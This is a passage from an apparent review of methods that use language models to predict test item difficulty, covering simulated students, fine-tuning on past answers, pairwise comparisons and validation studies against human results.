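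The half-and-half group ranked the items best but had a larger RMSE than the 50 undergraduates alone. The researchers attribute the larger RMSE to the mixed group's lower average ability, which shifted all the difficulty estimates in one direction. A small RMSE can also be misleading. Llama 2 had the smallest of any single model, 1.37, although its difficulty estimates were unrelated to the human ones.

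A larger pool of models does not necessarily do better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Park and colleagues, who had 65 models answer a set of questions and fitted a Rasch model to the results. The estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.35 with human difficulties. Those questions came from a university database course, so the subject may explain some of the gap between this result and the algebra one, and 20 algebra items are too few to settle how well pooling works.

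The main argument for pooling is that the models make real mistakes without being told to act like weak students. Relying on real mistakes is also its main weakness today, because the models in the algebra trial are several generations old and a class of current leading models would make very few mistakes in college algebra. A developer would need to find models that are weak in the subject in roughly the way students are.

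### Asking one model to play students at different levels

With role-play, researchers ask a single model to answer as different students, so they don't have to search for weak models. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested role-play with ten open models on 631 multiple-choice mathematics items for grades 4, 8 and 12. The items came from NAEP, which publishes the percentage of students who answered each one correctly.

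The prompt for each simulated student included a grade and one of NAEP's four achievement levels: Below Basic, Basic, Proficient or Advanced. It also included a description of what students at that level can do and an instruction for the model to forget that it was an AI and answer as that student. The model wrote some reasoning and chose an option, which a program compared with the answer key. A full class had 300 students, of whom 25% were Below Basic, 35% Basic, 25% Proficient and 15% Advanced, roughly as in NAEP's results.

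The predicted facility is the share of the class that answers correctly. Suppose the simulated success rates on one item are 30%, 50%, 75% and 95% at the four levels, from lowest to highest. The predicted facility is then 0.25 × 30 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.15 × 95, or 58%. For a weaker population, with 40% of students at the lowest level and 35%, 20% and 5% at the others, the same success rates give 49%. A developer can therefore adapt the prediction to the intended students without running the model again.

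The simulated mistakes can look natural. One grade 4 item asks how many more weeks a girl must save $20 to buy a $240 flute if she has already saved for three weeks. Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google, answered as a Below Basic student by calculating 20 times 3 as 50. It then went wrong in the subtraction and picked the largest answer option. The simulation is not always this convincing. In an example from Llama-3-8b, the supposedly weak student made an arithmetic error but still chose the right option, so the error did not affect the score.

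With classes of 300, the correlations between predicted and real facilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the model and the grade. Averaging the predictions of three Gemma models gave the best results, with correlations of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the three models that did best on the same items. Averaging all ten models, which avoids this selection, gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74. These correlations are still much higher than those from answer probabilities in reading and history.

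The Rasch model's difficulty estimates also separated easy items from hard ones fairly well. For the Gemma models, a randomly chosen hard item had a higher estimated difficulty than a randomly chosen easy one roughly 77% to 90% of the time.

Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at simulating students. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of the items when it answered normally, but its simulated classes reached correlations of only 0.46 to 0.56. Gemma-2-9b solved 72% and reached 0.61 to 0.74. But Gemma-3-27b solved 83% and was among the best simulators, while Llama-3-8b solved about as many and was the worst. A model's family may matter as much as its skill at mathematics.

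Results also varied by topic. In grade 8, Gemma-2-9b had a rank correlation of 0.77 on measurement items but only 0.45 on algebra and geometry. A developer who ranked draft questions this way would get a much less reliable order for some topics than for others.

### Class size and student names

Acquaye and colleagues also varied how many students they simulated and how they identified each one. For the named classes, they used 48 first names, divided evenly among two genders and four US racial or ethnic groups. The table shows the correlations for Gemma-2-9b.

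| Simulated class | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students, no names | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 50 students, ID numbers | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 50 students, all with the same name | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 50 students, varied names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 300 students, no names | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Varied names helped at least as much as making the class six times larger. The researchers do not know why. The names may lead the model to answer according to stereotypes about how different groups perform, or they may make the prompts less alike, so the model repeats itself less. ID numbers such as STU000142 also helped, though less than names, which supports the second explanation because the numbers carry no stereotype.

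The gain of 0.07 to 0.10 from varied names may also be partly due to chance, since the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on which name all 50 simulated students shared. ID numbers are probably the safer choice for a testing body, which would otherwise have to explain why it gave its simulated students racially distinctive names.

The method needs little computing power. Gemma-2-9b took a little over four hours on one graphics card to answer all 631 items as a simulated class of 300. Llama-3.3-70B took up to 48 hours on four cards and gave worse results.

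### How far role-play carries over to other tests

NAEP's released items and their results are public, so the models may have been trained on them. The researchers reply that a model which had memorised the percentages should have been able to state them when asked, and none could. This is a good argument that the models had not memorised the percentages, but a weaker one that they had not memorised the questions, which could still affect how a model answers when it plays a student.

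The same procedure was much less successful on other questions. The researchers applied it, with Gemma-2-9b and 300 simulated students, to 150 of the learning platform Eedi's mathematics questions for British middle-school pupils. The correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for the same model on NAEP. A model they trained on real Eedi results did slightly worse, at 0.28, so these questions may be hard to predict by any method.

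The details of the procedure probably matter too. LanguageCert's role-play trial, which reached only about 0.45, had GPT-4 answer for whole groups of test takers at once, whereas the NAEP researchers prompted for each simulated student's answer separately. The subjects also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the method.

A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. According to Wang and colleagues, Benedetto and colleagues wrote a prompt that had one version of GPT-3.5 play students at five levels. On all three exams tested, the simulated students' scores generally rose with their level. The same prompt worked less well with a later version of GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, so a developer who switches models should check again that scores rise with level.

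### Asking directly how hard an item is

Acquaye's team checked whether simulating 300 students was necessary by asking each model directly what percentage of students in the grade would answer the item correctly. They asked once with the model's randomness turned off, then ten times with a little randomness, and averaged the ten replies. Neither method worked. For the ten open models, the correlations with the real percentages ranged from about −0.14 to 0.14, and GPT-4o did no better than 0.15 in any grade.

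Newer models do better on other tests. Xiong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of medical items, and its ratings had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.44 on the USMLE items and 0.49 on the PANCE items. The best open model they tried, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.35 and 0.41. Both models' correlations were higher than the best the project got from answer probabilities, though Gemma's were only marginally higher.

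Newer models do not always estimate difficulty better. Wang's team asked several models to label 1,443 reading and writing items from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the real difficulty levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises labelling a hard item easy more than labelling it medium. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.58 with its randomness turned off. At its default setting it scored 0.45 and labelled 54% of the items correctly, whereas labelling every item easy would have been right for about 36%. The more recent GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1 at the default settings and tended to label items as easier than they were.

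Direct questions therefore do not always fail as they did on NAEP. The models there were older and mostly small, and a percentage of correct answers may be harder to estimate than a rating or a label. A researcher would have to try both direct questions and role-play with a current model on the same items to find out whether role-play is still worth the extra computing. The medical trial does not settle this, because its models answered as themselves rather than as students.

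Direct questions often work better as comparisons. Xiong's team showed each model two medical items and asked which would be harder for the people taking the exam. They compared every item with at least 40 others and asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed. If the two replies disagreed, each item got half a win. To turn the wins into a scale they used the Bradley–Terry model:

P(item i beats item j as the harder one) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_i − d_j)))

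This has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second item in place of the student. If item i is one unit harder than item j, the language model should pick i as the harder item about 73% of the time. A program then finds the difficulty values d that best fit all the comparisons.

With Gemma 4 31B, the resulting scale had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.42 on the USMLE items and 0.44 on the PANCE items, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the same model's ratings. The model ordered roughly 64% of all pairs correctly, and more than 80% of the pairs furthest apart in difficulty. For most models, 10 to 15 comparisons per item gave about 95% of the correlation that 40 gave, so a developer doesn't have to compare every item with every other. More comparisons did not help Gemma 3 27B, an older model whose correlation on the PANCE items stayed at about 0.06.

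Comparison suits a developer who only wants to sort drafts by difficulty. The values of d are not on the test's own scale, so a developer who wants to use them as difficulty estimates would also need to include some anchor items in the comparisons. Like a rating, a comparison doesn't show how students of different ability would do on an item.

### Describing which skills each student has

A level such as Basic leaves open what the student can and cannot do. Two students with the same total score may fail different items, one because she cannot borrow in subtraction and the other because he cannot simplify fractions. Zhou's team built their simulated students from such gaps, in six steps:

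1. List the skills that the test requires. Theirs had 15 fraction subtraction items and five skills: basic subtraction of fractions, simplifying, separating a whole number from a fraction, borrowing from the whole number, and converting a whole number into a fraction.
2. Represent each simulated student by a yes or no for each skill. Five skills give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible profiles.
3. Turn each profile into sentences, for example that the student makes systematic errors when a problem requires borrowing.
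4. Decide how many students get each profile. Without information about the population, every profile is equally likely. With it, the profiles follow their estimated frequencies among real students.
5. Give the model one profile together with the whole test, record the answers, and repeat for every simulated student.
6. Analyse the grid of right and wrong answers as if it came from a human pilot.

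The prompt asked the model to act as an experienced mathematics teacher, not as the student, and predict exactly what a student with this profile would write. The test used open answers, so the model had to produce a specific number each time instead of choosing from a list.

Two of the items show why this might work. Calculating 6/7 − 4/7 takes only basic subtraction, but calculating 4 1/3 − 2 4/3 also requires borrowing, because 4/3 is larger than 1/3. If the model follows the profiles, and 40% of the simulated students cannot borrow, no more than about 60% will get the second item right. The difficulty of an item then depends on which skills it requires and how many students lack them, so the model does not have to judge difficulty.

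The researchers compared the simulated answers with those of 536 middle-school students. They tested eight model configurations in three conditions: no profile, equally likely profiles, and profiles in realistic proportions. Without a profile, the model had to predict a typical student's answers, and its predictions were almost the same every time. In 536 attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash produced only 3 different patterns of right and wrong answers across the test, compared with 267 from the real students. With equally likely profiles, it produced 52.

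The table shows how well five of the configurations recovered the human Rasch difficulties. "Thinking" means the model wrote out reasoning before it answered.

| Model | Rank correlation: no profile | Equal | Realistic | RMSE: no profile | Equal | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking) | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 6.31 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Thinking) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 3.96 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
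| DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking) | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 5.95 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 4.46 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.99 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash gained the most, and nearly all of the gain came from using profiles at all. Its RMSE fell from 6.31 to 0.90, but this overstates the improvement. The starting figure was so high mostly because the simulated students made too few mistakes, and the Rasch model places an item extremely low on the scale when almost every student answers it correctly. An RMSE of 0.90 is much better but still large, since an error of that size would turn a 50% chance of success into 29% or 71%.

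The realistic proportions came from the same 536 students whose results served as the benchmark, so the researchers accept that this condition shows the most that population information can add. The column for equally likely profiles is a fairer guide for a new test because it uses no student answers. In that column, Gemini 3.0 Flash has a rank correlation of 0.86 and an RMSE of 1.30. A developer could also estimate the proportions from last year's students or from teachers' judgement, and the results would probably fall between those of the two conditions.

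Realistic proportions help only if the model plays each profile at about the right level. On average, DeepSeek's simulated students scored almost 3 points out of 15 higher than real students with the same skills. A third of the realistic class had all five skills, so the class as a whole became too strong and the RMSE rose from 1.07 to 1.67. The students simulated by Qwen 3.5 27B, which is smaller than the Qwen model in the table, were too weak. Even those with all five skills scored no higher than the average real student.

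Generating 100 simulated students cost about $4 with Gemini 3.0 Flash and $14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A full set of 536 would cost roughly $20 or $75, far less than recruiting people. Paying experts to list the skills and write the descriptions is likely to cost more, although some testing programmes already have lists of skills.

These are the highest rank correlations of any method here that uses only a model's answers, but they come from one run per condition on 15 items, which is too few for a precise estimate. Researchers have used this fraction test for decades and it is freely available online, so it may be in the models' training data. It also suits the method unusually well, because its items were designed around a small set of separate skills. Reading and history tests are much harder to break down into separate skills, and the trial included neither.

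## Training a model on past students' answers

A testing body that has run exams for years has a bank of old questions and thousands of students' answers to each. It can use these to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output matches the students' results, and then apply the model to new questions. Researchers call the training fine-tuning when it starts from an existing language model.

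To measure how well this works, researchers hold out some of the old items, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-out items with the students' results. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the items into five groups and hold out each group in turn. They have to divide the data by item, not by student, because training on some students' answers to an item gives the model evidence of how hard that item is.

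Some researchers train a model to predict an item's difficulty directly. Others train it to imitate students' answers, then calculate the difficulty from the imitated answers. The second method uses much more data, because each old item has only one difficulty value but may have thousands of student answers.

### Predicting difficulty from features of the item

Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, used 5,170 mathematics and reading items for kindergarten to grade 5, all with known Rasch difficulties. They first had a language model give each item a single difficulty rating. Then they had it describe each item by its cognitive and linguistic features, and trained decision trees to predict difficulty from those features. A decision tree sorts items into groups by a series of questions, such as whether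 the solution takes more than two steps. Its prediction for a new item is the average difficulty of the training items in the same group. Razavi and Powers combined many trees and held out 600 items in each subject.

| Method | RMSE, mathematics | RMSE, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the item's grade | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Direct ratings | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Extracted features | 0.81–0.83 | 0.72–0.73 |

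The direct ratings needed human results too, because Razavi and Powers used known Rasch values to convert them to the test's scale.

The correlations with real difficulty were 0.81 to 0.83 for the direct ratings and 0.87 for the features. But the items span six grades, and predictions based only on grade would also correlate highly with difficulty, since fifth-grade items are harder than kindergarten ones. The errors allow a fairer comparison. In mathematics, 1 − (0.82 / 1.01)² is 0.34, so the features explain about a third of the variation in difficulty that grade does not. In reading they explain about half. The direct ratings explain about a fifth in mathematics and about a third in reading. An editor choosing among drafts for grade 3 needs to know about this remaining variation.

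*Synthetic Student Responses* (Hoyl, 2026) used extracted features to predict individual students' answers. The data were 251,851 answers by 1,875 students to 4,696 mathematics questions on Zapien, a Chilean learning platform. Google's Gemini models estimated features such as how many steps each question takes, how many misconceptions it might trigger and how plausible its distractors are. A neural network combined these features with the question's text and a short numerical profile that it learned for each student. It could then predict the probability that each of those students would answer a new question correctly. Hoyl counted any probability above 50% as a correct answer and fitted a Rasch model to the resulting grid of answers.

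On 470 held-out questions, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.78 with the real ones. Without the features from Gemini, the correlation was 0.68, and simple measures such as word count gave no improvement over the text alone. The RMSE was 1.19, which Hoyl equates to the error from about 5,818 real answers to the same questions. That is only about 12 answers per question, far fewer than the 100 or more that a pilot normally collects. The real difficulties were also rough, based on about 53 answers per held-out question. The 50% rule may have added to the error, because it turns a question that every student has a 60% chance of answering correctly into one that nobody gets wrong.

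People can discuss the features a model uses. If the model rates an item as hard because it takes five steps, the item's writer can check whether it does. In *When measurement meets machine learning*, Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers (2026) of the British Council describe a trade-off between this transparency and speed. Models that work straight from the text are the quickest to apply to new items, but their predictions are the hardest to connect to the ability the test is supposed to measure. The researchers consider this a serious drawback for language tests that help decide immigration or university admission. A review of 37 articles by the Maryland Assessment Research Center also found that older machine-learning methods remain relevant because people can interpret them. Hybrid methods, such as Duolingo's, build item features into the IRT model itself.

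### Training a model to answer at a given ability

Maeda, who worked for the US testing consortium Smarter Balanced, trained 61 copies of a small language model called DeBERTa, each to answer like a student of one ability. The abilities ran from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The procedure in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees* has five steps:

1. For each old item, use its known difficulty and discrimination to calculate the probability that a student of the given ability answers correctly.
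2. Divide the remaining probability among the distractors in the proportions in which real students chose them.
3. Train the copy for that ability to reproduce the four probabilities from the text of the options.
4. Draw 10,000 simulated examinees from the 61 copies, in proportions that match the intended grade, and generate their answers to old and new items.
5. Calibrate the new items, with the old ones as anchors.

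Suppose the right answer to an item is C, and a student at θ = 0 has a 60% chance of choosing it. Suppose also that, of the students who got the item wrong, 50% chose A, 30% chose B and 20% chose D. The copy for θ = 0 then learns to give C a probability of 0.60, A 0.20, B 0.12 and D 0.08.

Maeda had 466 English grammar items for grades 3 to 8 and 11, each answered by about 3,000 students on average, and held out 70 of them. The article's main result is a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and real probabilities of success across every combination of item and ability level. This correlation is high partly because able students do better than weak ones on almost any item. For facility, the correlation was 0.49 and the RMSE was 0.15. The real facilities had a standard deviation of 0.16, so predicting the average for every item would have been almost as accurate.

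For difficulty, the correlation was only 0.08. On 11 of the 70 items, weak and strong simulated examinees had nearly the same chance of success, which led to very inaccurate difficulty estimates. Without those items, the correlation was 0.59 and the RMSE 0.92. A developer couldn't just discard such items, though, because the problem here was with the model, not the items.

Maeda compared the method with two alternatives. Training DeBERTa to predict item parameters directly gave a correlation of 0.42 for difficulty, but the predictions hardly differed from one item to the next. A simulated pilot with 1,000 human test takers gave correlations of 0.99 for both facility and difficulty. Maeda generated those test takers' answers from the items' known parameters, so a real pilot would do slightly worse, but the gap is still very large.

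One likely cause of the errors is that the copies separated weak from strong students more sharply on the items they had trained on than on new ones. This is a sign of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. The overfitting was especially harmful because the training items also served as anchors. Maeda suggests setting aside some old items as anchors and never training on them.

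Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, needed only one model to cover students of all abilities. The prompt includes one of 20 labels, from "Critical" for the weakest students to "Exemplary" for the strongest, and the model learns how often students with each label choose each option. Few students fall at the extremes, so Ormerod smoothed the students' results before training models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to match them. For a new item, the model's probability of the right answer at each of the 20 levels gives a curve, from which a program estimates the item's difficulty and discrimination. The difficulty estimates tend to bunch around the average, so Ormerod spread them out with a correction fitted on separate items.

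The study used 754,000 answers to 275 multiple-choice items from a state's grade 6 English test, with five-fold cross-validation. The best model trained to imitate students had 14 billion parameters, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with real difficulty and 0.45 with real discrimination. ModernBERT, a smaller language model trained to predict difficulty and discrimination directly, reached 0.24 and 0.06. Still, a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in difficulty. Ormerod, who works for the testing company Cambium Assessment, considers such models useful for low-stakes pretesting but not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

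With 754,000 answers, Ormerod could measure precisely how hard each old item was, but the model had only 275 items from which to learn what makes an item easy or hard. Maeda cites a comparison by Benedetto of models trained on 4,000 to more than 100,000 items. Those models explained between 19% and 62% of the variation in difficulty, depending on the exam, and did better with more items. Few testing bodies have that many comparable items.

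### Training on pairs of answers

Multiple-choice items are relatively easy to simulate because the model only has to choose an option. For open-ended items, the model has to write an answer, which then has to be marked. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for open-ended items.

They first trained a small Llama model on real students' answers. Each training prompt contained the question, any reading passage and the student's ability. But the stated ability often had little effect on the trained model's answers, probably because this kind of training rewards the model equally for reproducing each word of an answer, whether or not that word reveals the student's ability.

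The second round of training corrects this with pairs of answers. An IRT model for items with partial credit gives the probability of each score for a student of known ability. It can be written as a ratio:

P(score y) / P(score y − 1) = e^(a(θ − b + d_y))

Here θ, a and b are ability, discrimination and difficulty as before, and d_y adjusts how hard it is to gain the y-th point. For example, an item worth two points might have a = 1, b = 0, d_1 = 0.5 and d_2 = −0.5. A student at θ = −1 would then score 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. For a student at θ = 1, the probabilities would be 8%, 35% and 57%.

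Suppose the weaker student wrote an answer that scored 0. The researchers pair it with other students' answers to the same item whose scores would have been clearly less likely for this student, such as 1 or 2. They then train the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the first answer in each pair more probable for a student at θ = −1 and the second less probable, even though the second is better work.

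If the weaker student's answer scored 2, it forms no pairs, because no other score is less likely at that ability. Two answers with the same score also never form a pair. The pairs therefore teach the model what quality of work to produce at each ability, and it learns wording mostly from the first round.

To estimate the difficulty of new items, the researchers draw simulated students with the same spread of ability as the real ones and have the model write an answer for each. A second Llama model, trained on human marking, scores the answers. The researchers then group the students by ability to the nearest tenth and refit the IRT model to get the difficulty estimates.

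The team tested SMART on 49 grade 6 reading items from Smarter Balanced, with about 85,000 answers, and on 50 Java programming problems, with 10,834 first attempts by 246 college students. In each of five rounds, they trained on 60% of the items (about 30), used 20% to choose settings and held out the remaining 20%. The table gives the results for the larger Llama model (3 billion parameters).

| Method | Reading: correlation | Reading: RMSE | Java: correlation | Java: RMSE |
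|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT trained on difficulties | 0.49 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Difficulty of the most similar old items | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Role-play without training | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| First round of training only | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| SMART | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Training on students' answers clearly helped in both subjects, but it is less certain that the pairs added anything. With them, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.67 in reading and fell slightly in Java. With 49 items, a correlation of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.08, so neither change is strong evidence either way. In reading, simply copying the difficulty of the old item with the most similar text worked almost as well as SMART.

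The pairs did make the model follow the stated ability much more closely. The rank correlation between the ability in the prompt and the score of the resulting answer rose from 0.52 to 0.77 in reading and from 0.22 to 0.56 in Java. This would help a developer who wants to see what weak and strong students might write, even if the difficulty estimates are no better.

Some of the error in the difficulty estimates also comes from marking. On the reading items, the scoring model and human markers agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for items the model had not seen before, but it still leaves some marking error. Some simulated answers copied out the passage, repeated themselves or went off topic, and the scoring model often marked these wrongly.

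### Finding types of students in the data

Maeda, Ormerod and the SMART team all described each student by a single number. Zhou and colleagues used a list of skills, chosen in advance, to account for students of equal ability who make different mistakes. Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, looked for types of student in the answers themselves.

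The study used 1.38 million answers by 4,918 students to 948 mathematics questions on Eedi. Latent class analysis grouped students with similar patterns of right and wrong answers, and five groups fitted the data best. For each group, Claude Opus 4.5 used the five questions on which the group did best compared with the other groups, and the five on which the group did worst, to write a description of a student in that group. One type, the "Conceptual Reasoner", can explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but cannot work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4.

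Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then estimated how likely each type was to choose each option in each question. A regression predicted difficulty from the question's topic and the average and spread of the five types' chances of answering correctly. In five-fold cross-validation on 900 questions, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.274, compared with 0.367 for the best earlier method. They explained 69% of the variation in difficulty, compared with 53% for the earlier method.

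The comparison is weaker than it looks. Krishnan and Savelka took the earlier figures from a study by Feng and colleagues, who used only 327 Eedi questions, left out those with diagrams, divided the data differently and made their own estimates of how hard the questions were for students. Krishnan and Savelka also did not run their method without the five types, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from using the types. A newer language model or the larger number of training questions could explain part of it.

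Even so, the result suggests that Eedi's questions are more predictable than they seemed in the role-play trial by Acquaye's team. Explaining 69% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, compared with 0.31 in that trial. The two projects used different questions and models, but the main reason for the gap may be that the regression learned from about 720 questions with known difficulties in each round.

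### Weak students who write too well

WestEd, a US research organisation, ran into a different problem while trying to produce sample answers for the panels that decide how good a student's work must be to reach each level. Quesen (2026) reported the results to officials from US states in *The “Too Good” Problem*. The project used five grade 8 NAEP reading items, all with written answers. Two models each wrote ten answers per item at six levels of ability. One was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on just over 30 student answers. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the marking rubric and sample answers in its prompt. Quesen later dropped one item, which was marked only right or wrong, because its answers did not vary meaningfully.

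Neither model wrote convincing answers for weak students. Even at ability levels where students should struggle, the fine-tuned model cited evidence from the text in 70% to 100% of its answers. This evidence was sometimes wrong. Answering as a student near the Basic level, the model called a merchant in one story greedy for asking a high price for five eggs, but the merchant had eaten the eggs and owed money for them. On the hardest item, the only one about an informational text, Gemini's answers did not even get longer as the stated ability rose.

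Quesen concludes that such answers would score too high and make items look easier than they are, especially difficult items with written answers. This follows logically, but WestEd did not calibrate the items or compare estimated difficulties with real ones, so the size of the bias is unknown. The fine-tuned model was also trained on far fewer answers than the tens of thousands used for SMART.

SMART made the opposite error on some of its hardest tasks. On items that required students to summarise the main idea of a passage or write an introduction with a thesis, even the strongest simulated students often just listed facts from the text. They received partial credit, so the items looked harder than they were. Developers therefore can't correct the bias by adding a fixed amount to the estimated difficulty of every hard item. The direction of the error depends on whether the model is worse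 at imitating weak students or strong ones, which may differ between types of task.

### New topics, formats, curricula and year groups

Nearly all of these results come from held-out items drawn from the same bank as the training items, so a new fractions question resembles dozens of old ones. Maeda makes it a condition of the method that old and new items match in design and in what they measure. The published figures are therefore little guide to how students will do on a test that introduces something new, which is when a developer most needs a prediction.

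A **new topic** lacks the similar old items that a prediction depends on. Copying the difficulty of the most similar old item worked well in reading, where similar texts tend to come with similar tasks, but poorly in Java, where two problems can read alike and differ greatly in difficulty. Krishnan and Savelka's five types are also specific to their material. Knowing that a student is good at standard fraction equations doesn't help much with a history item, and finding new types requires student answers on the new material, which the developer was hoping to avoid collecting.

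The best evidence on a **new format** comes from Ormerod's second trial, which used 667 medical licensing items from a 2024 competition, 466 for training and choosing settings and 201 for testing. Most of the training items had four or five options, whereas every test item had at least six and most had seven. The best Qwen3 model reached a correlation of 0.38 and an RMSE of 0.288. Giving every item the average difficulty produced an RMSE of 0.31, and *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models* had reached 0.292 with a group of small models. Ormerod notes that another team did far better when it tested on part of the training set, which suggests that the change in options partly explains the weak result. The competition also supplied no student answers, which put Ormerod's model at a disadvantage because he had to assume that all wrong options were equally popular.

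Written answers are harder still, because both the simulation and the marking have to carry over. In *S-GRADES* (2026), researchers gave language models five scored examples from one set of student writing and had them mark another set. For Llama 4 Scout, agreement with human markers fell by 47% in one case and by 96% in another. Agreement fell much less for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini's even improved in one case. The researchers made only one random choice of examples, so the exact figures could change, but a scoring model that works on one kind of task may fail on another.

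A **new curriculum** changes what students know while the wording of the items stays the same. Hoyl's network learned the profiles of 1,875 students in Chile, and Hoyl warns that the results may not hold in countries with different school systems. The same problem can arise within one country. If a ministry moves percentages from grade 7 to grade 5, the old answers come from grade 5 students who had never studied them, so the model will overestimate how hard percentage items are. Hoyl tested the network on held-out questions but with students whose profiles it had already learned, so the trial didn't show whether those profiles would suit the next year's students.

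A **new year group** causes a further problem for decision trees, because they predict an item's difficulty by averaging the difficulties of training items. A forest trained on items for kindergarten to grade 5 cannot rate a grade 8 item as harder than the hardest of these, however many steps the item takes. Other models can predict difficulties outside the range of their training data, but that data cannot show whether such predictions are accurate.

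A developer can estimate these risks by holding out a whole topic, format or grade from training instead of a random fifth of the items. If a model trained without geometry predicts how students did on the old geometry items almost as well as it does for the rest, it may also work for a topic that is new to the test. If its errors double on the geometry items, items on a new topic will need answers from real students.

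## Comparing the model with items whose human results are known

Before using any of these methods on new items, a developer should try it on old items that students have already answered. This kind of validation study needs no new data from students, but it can easily overstate how well a model performs. The old items may have been in the model's training data, they may be easier to predict than the new ones, or the developer may try so many prompts that one does well by luck.

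### Setting up the study

The study has six steps:

1. Describe the new items precisely, for example as four-option mathematics items for grade 8, and list all the old items that match them in subject, format and student population.
2. Draw items from the list at random, and set aside about a third of them until step 5.
3. Use the others to choose a model, a prompt and settings.
4. Write down the exact model version, prompt, settings and number of runs, along with the pass mark for each check.
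5. Run the complete procedure several times on the items set aside, and compare the results with the students'.
6. Report every planned comparison, including any that the model failed.

The list in step 1 should include items that earlier pilots rejected. An item bank mostly holds items that passed, but a batch of new drafts also contains faulty items and items that are far too hard. Testing the model only on items that passed would not show how it handles the ones a pilot is meant to catch. The old items also need enough human answers to give a reliable measure of their difficulty. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on primary-school mathematics items from a Dutch learning platform and used only items with more than 300 answers.

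Steps 2 and 3 keep the choice of prompt separate from the measurement of accuracy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of the use of language models in place of people in behavioural research, describes a design by Manning and Horton. They sampled at random from a defined set of situations, then used one part of the sample to find the best prompts and the other to estimate accuracy. The estimate is valid for the whole set even if the model has memorised some of it. But new test items are outside the set of old ones, so memorisation remains a problem for test developers.

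Xiong and colleagues used a similar method for their medical items. They held out 201 of the 667 USMLE items and 158 of the 528 PANCE items, chose the best models on the remaining items, and planned eight combinations of model results and simple text features. They then scored each combination once on the held-out items and reported all eight. The best reached rank correlations of 0.45 on USMLE and 0.49 on PANCE.

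Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect a model's estimates. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 to estimate the share of students who would answer each true/false question in a machine learning exam correctly. The rank correlation with the real results was 0.35 when they gave the model one question at a time and 0.08 when they gave it all the questions at once. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used items from Brazil's national university entrance exam, also found that the choice of prompt shifted the estimates, and that some prompts asking for a lot of reasoning made them more variable.

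A company can also change the model behind a product name, so the developer should record a dated version, as Kolesnikova and her co-authors did with GPT-4o. A newer version needs its own validation study, because it may do worse than the old one, as GPT-5.4 did in Wang and colleagues' study. An open model saved on the developer's own computers stays the same.

Repeated runs show how much a result depends on randomness in the model's answers. Five complete runs are a reasonable minimum, and the developer should report the range of the correlations as well as their average. Averaging the predictions from several runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that all the runs share.

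A model can give consistent answers about which items are harder and still be wrong. Xiong's team asked models which of two PANCE items was harder, then asked again with the order reversed. Gemma 3 27B picked the same item both times for 82% of the pairs, but only 54% of those consistent choices were right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma 4 31B was consistent on 86% of the pairs, and 67% of its consistent choices were right.

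The thresholds the model must meet should depend on its intended use. A developer who only wants to rank drafts might require a rank correlation clearly above 0.50, even at the lower end of its uncertainty range. One who wants starting estimates for calibration would also set a maximum RMSE. These thresholds involve judgement, and writing them down before seeing the results stops the developer from relaxing them afterwards.

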